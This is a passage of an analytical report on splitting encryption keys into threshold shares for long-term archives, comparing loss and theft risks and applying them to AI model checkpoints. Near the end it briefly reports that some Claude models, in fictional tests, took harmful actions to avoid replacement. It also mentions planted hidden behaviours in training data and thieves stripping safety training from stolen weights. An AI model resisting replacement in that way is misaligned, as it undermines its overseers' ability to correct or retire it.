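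After a key change, the old shares no longer open the current files, but they still open any copy stored before the change. According to HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot*, administrators need the original shares to open a restored backup. Administrators control Entrust's modules with a set of smart cards. If one card is lost or fails, the customer has to replace the whole set, which takes the required number of working cards and their passphrases. The old cards still work with old data on backup tapes or other computers, so Entrust recommends erasing them as soon as the new set exists.

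The two instructions conflict because an owner who erases the old cards at once can no longer open the old backup tapes. The safe order is to issue the new shares, test them, make a new backup that they can open, and only then destroy the old shares and backups.

Destroying the old backups is not enough by itself, because a thief may already have copied them. Destroying the old shares works even then. Under 3-of-5, once three of the old shares and all their copies are gone, the remaining two can't restore the old key. A former shareholder who refuses to return a card therefore does no harm as long as at least three of the others have destroyed theirs. Second copies make this harder, because the owner has to account for ten objects instead of five. Barker and Barker advise planning for destruction when copies are made, for instance by recording who received each one, and warn that deleting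 a file may leave recoverable traces.

### What makers and NIST recommend

Most published advice on thresholds comes from companies that sell the products concerned.

Vault also defaults to 3-of-5 for the recovery shares of installations that open automatically, according to HashiCorp's *operator init*, which doesn't explain the choice. The example commands in HashiCorp's manuals use 2-of-3, 4-of-7, 9-of-15 and 1-of-1 to illustrate the syntax, not to recommend a threshold. Anyone who accepts the default is in effect assuming a cost ratio for which 3-of-5 is best.

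| Source | Sells the product | Threshold | Copies, checks and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp | Yes | 3-of-5 by default | Optional test of new shares |
| Entrust's *Security Worlds* | Yes | Fewer than all the cards | Erase old cards after replacement |
| Thales' *Backup and Restore* | Yes | Enough spare shareholders to cover absences | Several backups, one off-site; rehearse every six months |
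| Microsoft | Yes | At least 3 | Review when staff change; record every handover |
| Barker and Barker | No | None given for backups | Copies in separate places; check each periodically |

Entrust advises against requiring every card because an error on one would make the whole set unusable, and the customer would have to start again with new keys. Thales suggests starting with the number of people who can reasonably be present each time, then adding enough others to allow for holidays, illness and travel. It also recommends rehearsing the recovery plan at least twice a year. In the table of checks, this lowers the risk under 3-of-5 to 0.0025%. Thales profits when customers buy more backup devices, but the arithmetic supports its advice on rehearsals, which mainly take up the customer's time.

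For the keys that protect its cloud-based hardware module, Microsoft advises a threshold of at least three and sets an upper limit of ten. It notes that a higher threshold is more secure but takes more administration. The risks also depend on the total number of shares. Both 3-of-3 and 3-of-10 meet the minimum, but at the rates used above, 3-of-3 has a 14% risk of loss, and theft is about eleven times likelier under 3-of-10 than under 3-of-5. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* also contains an example that falls below the minimum, in which four people have one key each and any two are enough. Theft under that rule is about thirty times likelier than under 3-of-5.

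Barker and Barker, who have no product to sell, warn that every extra copy of a key makes theft easier. If the owner can replace a key or derive it again, they suggest it may be better not to back it up. They permit both backup and archiving for a wrapping key as long as someone needs to decrypt the keys it encrypted. They want multiple copies of archived keys kept in physically separate places, away from the working data, and each copy checked periodically. Their guidance is a draft, on which NIST accepted comments until February 2026. Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on key management, still tells its readers to follow the previous revision.

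## Is a fixed number of shares the best rule?

A t-of-n rule treats all shares alike, since any t of them can open the archive. An owner could instead list which combinations open it, require shares from more than one department, or accept fewer shares after a waiting period. Such rules can work better than t-of-n when some shareholders are more reliable than others, or when a whole group may fail together. If the shares are alike and fail independently, the gain is usually small or zero.

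### Comparing every possible rule

Eyal searched all possible rules for the best one. He describes a rule as a list of key combinations, each of which opens the wallet. Three keys allow 18 rules. One is 2-of-3, three others each rely on a single key and ignore the rest, and another opens the wallet with key 3 alone or with keys 1 and 2 together.

Each key is safe, lost, leaked or stolen, so three keys have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of states. For each rule, Eyal adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the wallet fails, meaning that the owner can't open it or an adversary can. It counts as a failure even if both can open it, because they would bid against each other in fees to get their own transaction processed first, and the adversary could offer almost the whole balance and still profit.

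There are 166 rules for four keys, 7,579 for five and nearly eight million for six. Eyal checked every rule for up to five keys and used an evolutionary algorithm for six and seven. The algorithm starts with a random collection of rules, favours those that fail least often, makes small random changes to their key combinations and repeats this until the results stop improving. Where he could compare it with the full search, it came very close to the best rule. For six or seven keys, a better rule than the one it found may exist.

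This criterion weights loss and theft equally, a cost ratio of 1. An owner who fears theft much more than loss can get a different answer, even with only two keys.

### When one key beats two

An owner with two keys can require both, accept either, or use only one. Eyal proves that using only one is best whenever the chances of loss and leakage differ by less than the chance of theft.

Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost, a 2% chance of leaking and a 1% chance of being stolen. A wallet with one key then fails 5% of the time. A wallet with two keys fails 5.95% of the time, whether it requires both or accepts either. Two keys do worse because one theft causes failure under both rules. It locks the owner out if the wallet requires both keys and lets the thief in if the wallet accepts either.

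The result depends heavily on weighting theft and loss equally. With these rates, requiring both keys becomes better once theft is about 1.3 times as bad as loss, and accepting either key becomes better if theft is less than about 0.7 times as bad. An archive owner's weighting is unlikely to fall within that narrow range.

For three keys, Eyal confirms that the common 2-of-3 rule is best when loss and leakage are about equally likely. It also does well when every fault is rare, which is the range that matters most. If loss is much likelier than leakage, the owner should accept any one key, and if leakage is much likelier, the owner should require all three. Uneven rules, such as accepting either key 3 alone or keys 1 and 2 together, are best in some settings where theft is common.

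A fourth key is harder to use well. If theft is the only possible fault, going from three keys to four, or from five to six, brings no improvement. With a 1% chance of theft per key, 2-of-3 fails 0.03% of the time, while 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 both fail 0.06% of the time. Similarly, under the binomial formulas for shares, adding one shareholder could not reduce both risks, but adding two could.

### An uneven rule for four keys

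When theft is possible and the other faults are rare and about equally likely, Eyal finds that the best four-key rule gives one key more weight than the others. The wallet opens with keys 1, 2 and 3, or with key 4 and any one of the others. For a split key, an owner can set this up with Shamir's ordinary scheme by making five shares with a threshold of three and giving two of them to shareholder 4.

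The rule is a smaller discovery than it looks. A thief needs key 4 and at least one other, or else all three others. If each key has the same compromise rate c, the chance of this is

c × [1 − (1−c)³] + (1−c) × c³ = 3c² − 2c³,

which is also the chance of theft under 2-of-3. The same algebra with u in place of c shows that the chances of loss are equal too, and so is the chance that both happen together. Four identical keys under the uneven rule are therefore exactly as safe as three of them under 2-of-3. The owner might as well not recruit the fourth shareholder.

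The uneven rule does help if shareholder 4 is more reliable than the others. Suppose the fourth is a bank with a 1% chance of losing its share and a 0.4% chance of leaking it, while the other three have the usual rates of 5% and 2%.

| Rule | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 (the bank and two others) | 0.056% | 0.35% |
| 2-of-4 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Uneven rule | 0.024% | 0.16% |
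| 3-of-4 | 0.0013% | 0.86% |

The uneven rule more than halves both risks compared with 2-of-3. Of these four rules, it is the best choice if theft is between about 1.2 and 31 times as bad as loss. But a dishonest bank needs only one accomplice, and if the bank refuses to help, the other three must all take part.

### Keys with different weaknesses

Owners can also choose keys that fail in different ways. Eyal gives each of three keys a total fault rate of 10%, divides it differently between loss, leakage and theft, and finds the best rule for each mixture. Two of his results are:

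| Keys 1 and 2 | Key 3 | Best rule | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% loss, 5% leak | 5% loss, 5% leak | Any two keys | 1.45% |
| 5% loss, 5% leak | 10% leak, never lost | Key 3 with either of the others | 1.22% |

In the second row, the owner always has key 3 and is locked out only by losing both of the others, a chance of 0.05², or 0.25%. An adversary needs both key 3 (a 10% chance) and at least one of the others (9.75%), a combined chance of about 0.98%. The total chance of lockout or theft is 1.22%.

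Like key 3, a share that its holder has copied many times is hard to lose and easier to steal, so it makes sense to require it every time. If key 3 instead had a 10% chance of loss and could never leak, the best rule would let it open the wallet alone.

These results assume that the keys fail independently and that the owner knows every rate. Eyal notes that keys would not be independent if an owner kept two in one place or if two employees defected together. Wrong rates do more damage to a rule tailored to them. If key 3 turns out to have a 5% chance of loss on top of its 10% chance of leaking, the rule that always requires it fails 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a plain 2-of-3 rule. An owner who is guessing at the rates is safer with a rule that doesn't depend on any one share.

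### Should the threshold fall over time?

Ray and Saraswathi keep the plain threshold but let it change with time. In their basic formula, a and b set how quickly the user's and the attacker's chances of access fall as the threshold rises. With their illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best ratio of threshold to keys is 0.77, which lies between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. (Their appendix prints an extra 2 in the formula, but their own equations lead to the version without it.)

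Besides equating 2-of-3 with 4-of-6, the formula counts access shared by the user and an attacker as only half a loss. That may be reasonable for coins, since only the user or the attacker can end up with them. But if a thief decrypts a copy of a confidential file, the owner has lost all of its secrecy, despite still having the file.

If shared access counts as a full loss, the same algebra gives a best ratio of 1/√a, or all the keys when a is 1 or less. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the best ratio rises from 58% of the keys to 100%. Eyal's criterion, which treats shared access as complete failure, suits an encrypted archive better.

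Ray and Saraswathi account for time by assuming that the user's and the attacker's chances of access both shrink steadily. They conclude that the threshold should start high and fall later. In their example, a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold its bitcoin with a 2-of-3 threshold. After one year, any one of the three can spend the coins. After five years, the chairman can also spend them alone, in case all three have lost their keys or died in a plane crash.

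The reasoning is that once attackers become less likely to succeed, a high threshold still locks the owner out as often but prevents fewer thefts. In this model, the owner's loss of keys justifies lowering the threshold only if the attacker's chances also change. If those chances improve, for instance because the owner exposes the keys by using them often, the threshold should still fall under the model unless the attacker gains access faster than the owner loses it.

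Their formula does not support that last claim, because it raises the threshold whenever the attacker's chances grow, however slowly. For example, with a = 1, b = 1.5 and a change of threshold after five years, the best threshold rises from 60% to 72% of the keys if the user's access shrinks by 10% a year and the attacker's grows by 1% a year.

An archive faces a growing threat, because a thief who has copied a share usually keeps it and can collect others over the years. Whether the threshold should fall over time depends on whether the risk of theft rises along with the risk of loss. Suppose that over twenty years u rises from 5% to 18.5%, while c stays at 2% because the shareholders guard their shares well. By the binomial formulas, 2-of-5 is at first better than 3-of-5 only if theft is less than 0.3 times as bad as loss. By the end, it is better even if theft is up to about 11 times as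 bad. But if c also rises, to 7.8%, 2-of-5 is better only if theft is less than about 0.9 times as bad as loss. A falling threshold therefore suits owners whose shares go missing but seldom leak, and those owners could instead check their shares regularly and replace the missing ones.

### Rules built from groups

A company may want to require the agreement of several departments. For example, it may let any two of its three departments open the archive, with each department needing two of its three members. The owner first splits the key among the departments, then splits each department's share among its members. In the small example with the key 11, the line 11 + 5x modulo 17 gives the departments 16, 4 and 9. The owner then treats 16 as a key and splits it with a new line, say 16 + 3x, also modulo 17, which gives the members of the first department 2, 5 and 8. Any two of them can restore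 16, but one alone learns nothing about it. The owner splits the other two departments' shares the same way, using a new line for each.

Shareholders can do this with SLIP-39, a standard for writing shares as lists of ordinary words. Rusnak, Vejpustek and colleagues proposed it in *Shamir's Secret-Sharing for Mnemonic Codes* (2017) because an owner might otherwise find, years later, that no available program could combine the shares. Their early draft had only one level, but the later standard has two. The *slip39* software library, which implements the standard, allows up to 16 groups of up to 16 members each.

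Unchained, a company that holds one of three keys for its clients' bitcoin, welcomed the second level as a way to divide trust among employees with different security clearances. The table shows who can steal or block under four rules.

| Rule | Shares | Smallest sets that can steal the key | Smallest sets that can block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 9 | 126 sets of five | 126 sets of five |
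| Two of three departments, each 2-of-3 | 9 | 27 sets of four | 27 sets of four |
| Two of: family (2-of-3), lawyer (1-of-1), vault (3-of-5) | 9 | 3 sets of three | 3 sets of three |
| All of: 2-of-3, 2-of-5 and 4-of-5 | 13 | 150 sets of eight | 13 sets of two |

Blockchain Commons, which publishes a related format for shares, calls the rule with three departments a "grouped four-of-nine". The name can mislead, because only 27 of the 126 possible groups of four can open the archive. A group of four must include two people from each of two departments. Even five people can't open it if they are one entire department plus one person from each of the others.

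The family, lawyer and vault example comes from *slip39*. Although it has nine shares, the lawyer and two relatives can together steal the key or block a recovery. If every share has the usual 2% compromise rate, more than 99% of the theft risk involves the lawyer's share. The last rule in the table requires all three groups and is an example from *SLIP-39 Shamir Mnemonics*, the standard's reference software. A thief must collect eight shares, with enough from each group, but two people in the smallest group can block a recovery, as can any two in the group that needs four of five. With a 5% unavailability rate, the risk of key loss is about 3%. The software's developers warn that it does nothing to protect sensitive data, so an owner who uses it on a real key needs a computer with no network connection.

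Grouping shares by department helps most when all of a department's shares may be lost or stolen together. The next table compares the three-department rule with 5-of-9, where each department also holds three shares. The right-hand columns assume that each department has a 1% chance of a disaster that makes all its shares unusable, and a separate 1% chance that an intruder copies them all.

| Rule | Theft, independent shares | Loss, independent shares | Theft, with department events | Loss, with department events |
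|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.00004% | 0.0033% | 0.047% | 0.13% |
| Two of three departments, each 2-of-3 | 0.0004% | 0.016% | 0.037% | 0.088% |

If shares fail independently, the grouped rule is about eleven times as likely as 5-of-9 to allow theft and about five times as likely to lose the key. It becomes slightly better once department-wide events are likely enough. The advantage stays small because 5-of-9 already protects the key when any one department's shares are lost or captured, and neither rule protects it when two departments' shares are captured.

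In *shamir secret sharing*, the notes of a 2019 discussion, one speaker doubted that the standard's groups were worth much. The arithmetic supports this for groups of equal size. Groups matter more when the sizes differ. If seven engineers and two lawyers hold the nine shares of a 5-of-9 key, the engineers can open the archive without the lawyers. A rule that requires four engineers and one lawyer prevents this, but it lets the two lawyers together block every recovery. An owner with only two groups has to accept one of these problems, just as an owner with only two sites can't protect against both burglary and fire.

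Groups also make staff changes easier. When a member leaves, two colleagues can restore their department's number, 16 in the example, and draw a new line through it to make new shares, without assembling the main key. As with the main key, the old shares still work until their holders destroy them.

SLIP-39 also lets the owner encrypt the secret with a passphrase before splitting it. Trezor, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, explains that the standard deliberately does not check the passphrase. Every passphrase produces a working wallet, so the owner can keep a decoy. An archive has no use for such decoys, because a wrong passphrase produces a key that opens nothing. The passphrase acts as an extra required share that nobody can replace. If the owner has a 5% chance of forgetting it, the risk of key loss under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to 5.1%.

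### Recovery after a waiting period

A waiting period lets an owner combine a high threshold for ordinary use with a low one for emergencies. Bitcoin can enforce this directly, because a wallet can hold several spending conditions and the network's computers reject any transaction that uses a condition before its date. In the company treasury example, a thief with a single key cannot spend the funds during the first year, whatever equipment the thief has.

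After that year, either the company or a thief can spend the coins with one key. With a 2% compromise rate, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% under 2-of-3 to 5.9% under 1-of-3, while the risk of loss falls from 0.73% to 0.013%. The company can avoid the extra theft risk by moving its coins to a new wallet before the year ends, which restarts the waiting period. The low threshold then takes effect only if the executives have become unable to act or have forgotten the deadline. Bitcoin's time locks can add a way to spend coins but can't remove one, so a company that wanted its threshold to rise over time would have to move the coins.

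With an encrypted file, no network checks the date, so anyone who holds the file and t shares can restore the key immediately. An owner who wants a delay must arrange for somebody to withhold a share.

Suppose an owner chooses a 4-of-6 rule and gives the sixth share to a notary, who promises to notify the other shareholders of any request immediately and to release the share only after 30 days. Any four of the five ordinary shareholders can open the archive the same day, and any three can open it after 30 days with the notary's share. Compared with a plain 4-of-5 rule, this cuts the risk of key loss from 2.3% to 0.22%. It roughly triples the risk of theft, from 0.00008% to 0.00023%, if the notary's share is as exposed as the others. The delay gives the owner time to object to a thief's request, which lowers the theft risk somewhat, but it doesn't help if the thief breaks into the notary's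 safe or a court orders the notary to release the share early.

The owner could use a time-release network instead of a notary. Several organisations run computers that jointly publish a new, unpredictable number at fixed times, and the owner encrypts the sixth share so that only the number due on a chosen date can decrypt it. No single person can release the share early. But if enough operators collude, they can compute the number in advance, and if the network shuts down before the date, nobody can ever open the share. The operators also had to choose a threshold, so the owner's risk of theft or loss depends partly on their choice.

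Unlike on a blockchain, an owner who is still healthy as the fixed date approaches can't postpone it if a thief has already copied the encrypted share. The thief gains the share on that date, so the owner has to replace the wrapping key beforehand.

A puzzle that takes a known number of computing steps, and that can't be solved faster by using more machines, can impose a delay without a network. But the length of the delay depends on the speed of future computers, and somebody has to keep a machine running for the whole period.

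### Hiding who holds the shares

People who protect a password vault or a wallet sometimes give shares to friends and relatives, an arrangement known as social recovery. An owner who loses every device must then remember that the vault exists, who holds the shares and how many are needed. Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* that people forget these details. Fixed rules, such as 1-of-5 for Apple's recovery contacts or 3-of-5 for HTC's phones, leave less to remember, but they also let a thief know exactly how many people to compromise.

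Apollo gives real shares to the user's trusted contacts and random numbers in the same form to everyone else in the address book. Neither the contacts nor a thief can tell the real shares from the random numbers. When the user buys a new phone and gets back in touch with people, the phone collects what each contact's device holds and tries combinations until one produces the key. The user does not have to remember anything. In an example with 150 contacts, 20 are trusted and 10 of their shares are needed to recover the key. A user who remembers all the trusted contacts has to reach 10 people, one who remembers 40% of them has to reach about 30, and one who remembers none has to reach about 71.

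Trying every combination becomes too slow as the number of shares grows. There are 30 million ways to choose ten shares from thirty, and the phone would also have to try other set sizes because the right one is unknown. Mishra and colleagues write the key as a sum of several parts, all of them necessary, and split each part separately with a low threshold. In one of their examples, any five of a part's ten shares restore it. The phone can search small sets of shares and detect when one restores a correct part. With 30 contacts, the search took 0.12 seconds, compared with more than 25 hours with ordinary shares. However, a user who has reached enough trusted contacts overall may still be short of shares for one part and have to find more people.

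They report that a thief able to obtain shares from half of the contacts would recover the key less than 0.1% of the time. Hiding the shares cannot by itself explain this figure, because a thief who held half of 150 contacts' shares would on average have ten of the 20 real ones, and would meet a plain 10-of-20 threshold about 59% of the time. The low figure presumably reflects other features of their simulation, such as a higher threshold or the chance that somebody catches the thief partway. The design is only a prototype. It hides a vault's existence only if everybody's phone includes the software, and it does not prevent a contact whom a thief has compromised from tampering with a share.

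An organisation has less need for automatic rediscovery, since it should keep a record of its shareholders, but it could still use decoys. Suppose fifty employees each hold a sealed envelope, five containing the real shares of a 3-of-5 key and the rest containing random numbers. A thief who knows which employees hold the real shares needs only three envelopes. Without that knowledge, a thief who steals ten at random has about a 4.8% chance of getting at least three real shares, and must approach many more people, any of whom may report the theft. This protection depends on keeping the list of real shareholders secret, so the organisation has to guard it nearly as carefully as the shares.

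## When would a lost key destroy a model checkpoint?

Losing the key to an archived checkpoint destroys the model only if no readable copy of the weights survives elsewhere. Several readable copies usually exist while a model is in use. Once the developer retires it, the encrypted archive may be the only copy left, and losing either the key or the encrypted file would then destroy the model.

### Where the weights are

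During training, the machines regularly save checkpoints to working storage so that a breakdown doesn't waste the whole run. After release, serving machines load the weights into memory to answer requests, and staff may keep further copies for research. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND consulted about thirty experts on how to protect weights from theft. Even under fairly strict security, the report allows separate copies for training, research and production, as long as the developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places. The archive is one more copy, under two layers of encryption.

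Suppose a developer finds that three shares of a 3-of-5 archive key are missing while the model is still serving customers. The developer's staff can copy the weights from working storage into a new archive with new keys and shares. The old archive becomes useless, but the developer still has the model.

This works only if somebody notices the loss while a readable copy still exists. The developer should therefore open the archived file and compare it with the working one before switching off the last readable copy. After that, the developer can discover a loss but can't repair it.

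The rescued copy may not be exact either. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and RAND points out that versions with only four bits per weight still perform decently. Such a copy would answer much as before but would be a poor starting point for further training.

| Checkpoint | Readable copies outside the archive | Effect of losing the archive key |
|---|---|---|
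| Weights the developer has published | On outsiders' computers | None |
| Model in service | Serving machines and working storage | The developer encrypts the weights again |
| Retired model that some people still use | Serving machines, until the service ends | The same, until the service ends |
| Retired model, out of service | Often none | Permanent loss |
| Unreleased model | Research storage while staff are working on it, then often none | Permanent loss once the project is over |
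| Intermediate checkpoint | Working storage during the run, then often none | Permanent loss, even if the finished model survives |

The archive's threshold also does little to prevent theft while a model is in service, because a thief can steal whichever copy is easiest to reach. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, should approve each copy. Suppose one executive and any one of 19 colleagues can together make a copy. If each has the usual 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that an adversary controls such a pair is 0.02 × (1 − 0.98¹⁹), or 0.64%. That is about eighty times the theft risk of a 3-of-5 archive. Raising the archive's threshold to 4-of-5 would not stop this theft, though monitoring might. The choice of t matters most, for both theft and loss, once the archive holds the only copy.

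### The price of training it again

A developer that only wants an equally capable model can train another. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest training runs since then have probably cost more, and these figures probably leave out salaries and failed experiments. To replace a newly finished, unreleased model, the developer would have to pay the full cost again and wait months.

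Matching an older model's performance costs much less than training the original did. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's first study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the cost after m months is the original cost × 2^(−m/8).

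| Age of the model | Computing power needed to match it | If the model cost $78 million | If it cost $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | $78 million | $200 million |
| 1 year | 35% | $28 million | $71 million |
| 2 years | 12.5% | $9.8 million | $25 million |
| 4 years | 1.6% | $1.2 million | $3.1 million |

The table extends a trend that ended in 2023 and does not account for changes in the price of computing. A new model that reaches the same test scores may also be worse at something the tests don't measure. But even if the figures are several times too low, the commercial cost of losing a four-year-old checkpoint is small compared with what it cost to make.

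### Why a second run gives a different model

A developer who wants the same model back, rather than an equally good one, usually can't get it by repeating the training. The developer can record the random starting numbers and the random order of the data, but the arithmetic also varies between runs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Thousands of processors working in parallel may add up their results in a slightly different order each time. They keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last.

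The differences grow larger when a model learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. A program or a person scores the answers, and training favours the high-scoring ones. A slightly different model writes different answers, so it learns from different data. Engineers also intervene during a long run, for example by restarting it from an earlier checkpoint after a fault.

Two training runs of the same recipe tend to reach similar scores on broad tests but can differ in particular answers and habits. Anthropic describes each of its Claude models as unique in character and capabilities, but that is its impression of models it trained in different ways, not a measurement of how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

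The developer could in principle repeat the training run exactly if it has kept the data, their order, the random numbers, the code and the same kind of machines, and makes the software add numbers in a fixed order. But if it archived those records under the same wrapping key, they are lost along with the checkpoint.

Having an earlier version of the lost model can reduce the damage. If the developer still has a checkpoint from 90% of the way through a run, it has to repeat only the last tenth. If it has the model from before fine-tuning, the shorter training that shapes a model's behaviour, it has to repeat only that stage. In both cases the new model will be similar to the lost one but not identical. A developer that has only the finished model cannot reconstruct the intermediate checkpoints from it.

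### Evidence and research that depend on old weights

Investigators need a model's weights to find out how it would have answered a question that isn't in its logs. For example, testing a newer model can't show a court whether a retired one would have given other users the same dangerous advice. Researchers also need the original weights to check published findings about a model.

Intermediate checkpoints can show when something went wrong. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that someone may have planted in its training data, and the developer saved 16 checkpoints during the run. If the behaviour persisted after it appeared, investigators can find the first checkpoint that has it in four tests, starting with the eighth, then the fourth or the twelfth, and so on. With only the finished model, they would have to search all the training data.

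Intermediate checkpoints are the ones a developer is most likely to delete or store carelessly, because there are many of them. A checkpoint that can be used to resume training may be several times as large as the weights alone, because it also includes the training program's working state.

A developer under investigation may benefit from losing the evidence. If only its employees hold key shares, enough of them to block recovery can claim to have lost their shares, and investigators may be unable to prove otherwise. To prevent this, outsiders must together hold at least t shares, the number needed to recover the key. They could then open the archive without the developer, so no single outsider should hold all of those shares.

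### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company has to retire old models because serving costs rise roughly in line with the number of models. The company regards keeping the weights as an inexpensive way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

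Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers still have much to learn from old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement differently will make it less concerning to models. Losing a key would break the promise accidentally.

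The promise doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, and it doesn't cover unreleased models that saw little internal use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its website, and to others on request. Claude Opus 3 therefore still has readable copies outside any archive. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing this for every model, so other retired models may have no such copies.

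In November 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers. Anthropic did not explain in either statement how it stores the weights or who can unlock them.

An archive that must be kept for as long as the company exists needs a key that lasts just as long, so the key's shares need regular checks. At the rates used earlier, a 3-of-5 key that nobody checks for twenty years has a 4.7% chance of being lost.

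Key loss is a particular danger in a company's last months. When a company becomes insolvent, many employees leave at about the same time, and those who remain have more urgent work than checking key shares. If only employees hold shares of the key, insolvency can make most of the shares unavailable. The company's promise to keep the model would have expired by then, but a buyer of its assets might still want the weights, or a court might want them as evidence. Either might find that nobody can decrypt them.

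### What a thief gets, and for how long

A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, considers the loss of valuable intellectual property less serious than the loss of control. A thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and nobody can then decide who uses the model or for what.

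A developer can't recall leaked copies of a model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

A stolen model loses value over time. On the eight-month trend, a rival could match a two-year-old model using an eighth of the computing power it originally took, so stealing it would save much less than stealing a new one. If somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the thief gains little. RAND leaves published models out of its study because there is no longer any point in securing particular copies of them.

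Theft of an old model can still do harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the technical innovations behind a model, which the developer may still be using in newer ones. An old model with a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, is also worth guarding until openly available models can do the same.

For most checkpoints, the harm from theft probably falls with age relative to the harm from losing the weights. Theft does less harm as other models catch up, while the weights' value as evidence and for research doesn't depend on whether newer models are better. This applies less to a model whose main value was commercial, because losing it also does less harm over time.

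The owner of coins loses the same value whether the coins are stolen or the key is lost, and can lose it only once. A thief who copies model weights leaves the developer's copy intact, so the developer can suffer a second, separate harm if its own key stops working, and should add the two harms together.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND describes five levels of protection for weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 1 covers basics such as screen locks and staff training. Levels 2 through 5 affect how a developer could recover from a lost key.

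| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules for weights and keys | Rescuing a model after a key loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Outsiders, but not insiders | Encrypted weights on servers only; keys in a key-management system | Staff copy the weights from a working system |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few central copies; several people approve each new one | Staff need those approvals first |
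| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated machines; where available, hardware that never releases the weights or their key | Staff may be unable to get the weights out of a running model |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; no key-retrieval system | Losing a key is final for every copy it protects |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for key loss. At level 4, RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor creates the encryption key, keeps it and runs only approved code. That code may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. A thief who controls the rest of the machine therefore can't extract the weights, but neither can the developer's own staff. If the archive key is lost, the model may keep answering questions until the machine fails, but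 the developer will have no way to save it.

RAND's Level 5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars both alternative access to keys and systems for retrieving them. Read strictly, this rules out recovery shares, so a developer that followed it for every copy could permanently lose a model to one hardware failure. The developer could apply the policy only to its serving machines and keep a separate archive with a split key. But RAND also warns that a less secure copy elsewhere undoes otherwise thorough protection, so the archive would need to be as hard to steal from as the serving machines.

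RAND studied only theft and explicitly excluded availability and integrity. Its levels therefore don't account for permanent loss, and a developer that meets level 5 may have made that loss more likely.

RAND did not think anyone could achieve level 5 in 2024. It recommended developing devices like hardware security modules but designed to run AI models, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the two highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

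Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep these levels for weights and add a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A developer can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are also in documents, conversations and people's memories. This limits the protection any threshold can give against a commercial rival, who may be able to use the techniques to train a comparable model without stealing the weights.

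### Large files and small keys

RAND relies partly on the size of the weights to prevent theft, since a frontier model's weights can exceed a terabyte. One of its options at level 3 lets researchers run any code on a machine that holds the weights, but limits the data leaving that machine to 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying out a terabyte at that rate would take about 285 years. Because a thief might need only four bits per weight, or part of the model, RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. Copying out a tenth of a terabyte would still take about 28 years.

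In another of its examples, a weaker one, 50 researchers each have a monthly quota of one gigabyte. If all of them collude, they could remove 100 gigabytes in two months, or a terabyte in 20. The experts also disagreed about such limits, with some considering them very useful and others thinking them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Output limits don't protect the key, because 32 bytes would pass through a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in a third of a second. But a thief with the wrapping key still needs the encrypted file, which is as large as the weights, so the limits are worth applying to the archive as well.

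Limits on outbound traffic also slow down the owner. At level 4, RAND suggests limiting all traffic leaving a protected site to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying a model out over the network to restore it elsewhere would take twenty years. The developer would have to carry disks out instead, and would need to decide in advance who may approve this and who goes with the disks.

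### When the file burns and the key survives

Key shares can't restore the encrypted file if it is lost. A fire in South Korea showed how easily an organisation can end up with only one copy of a very large store of data.

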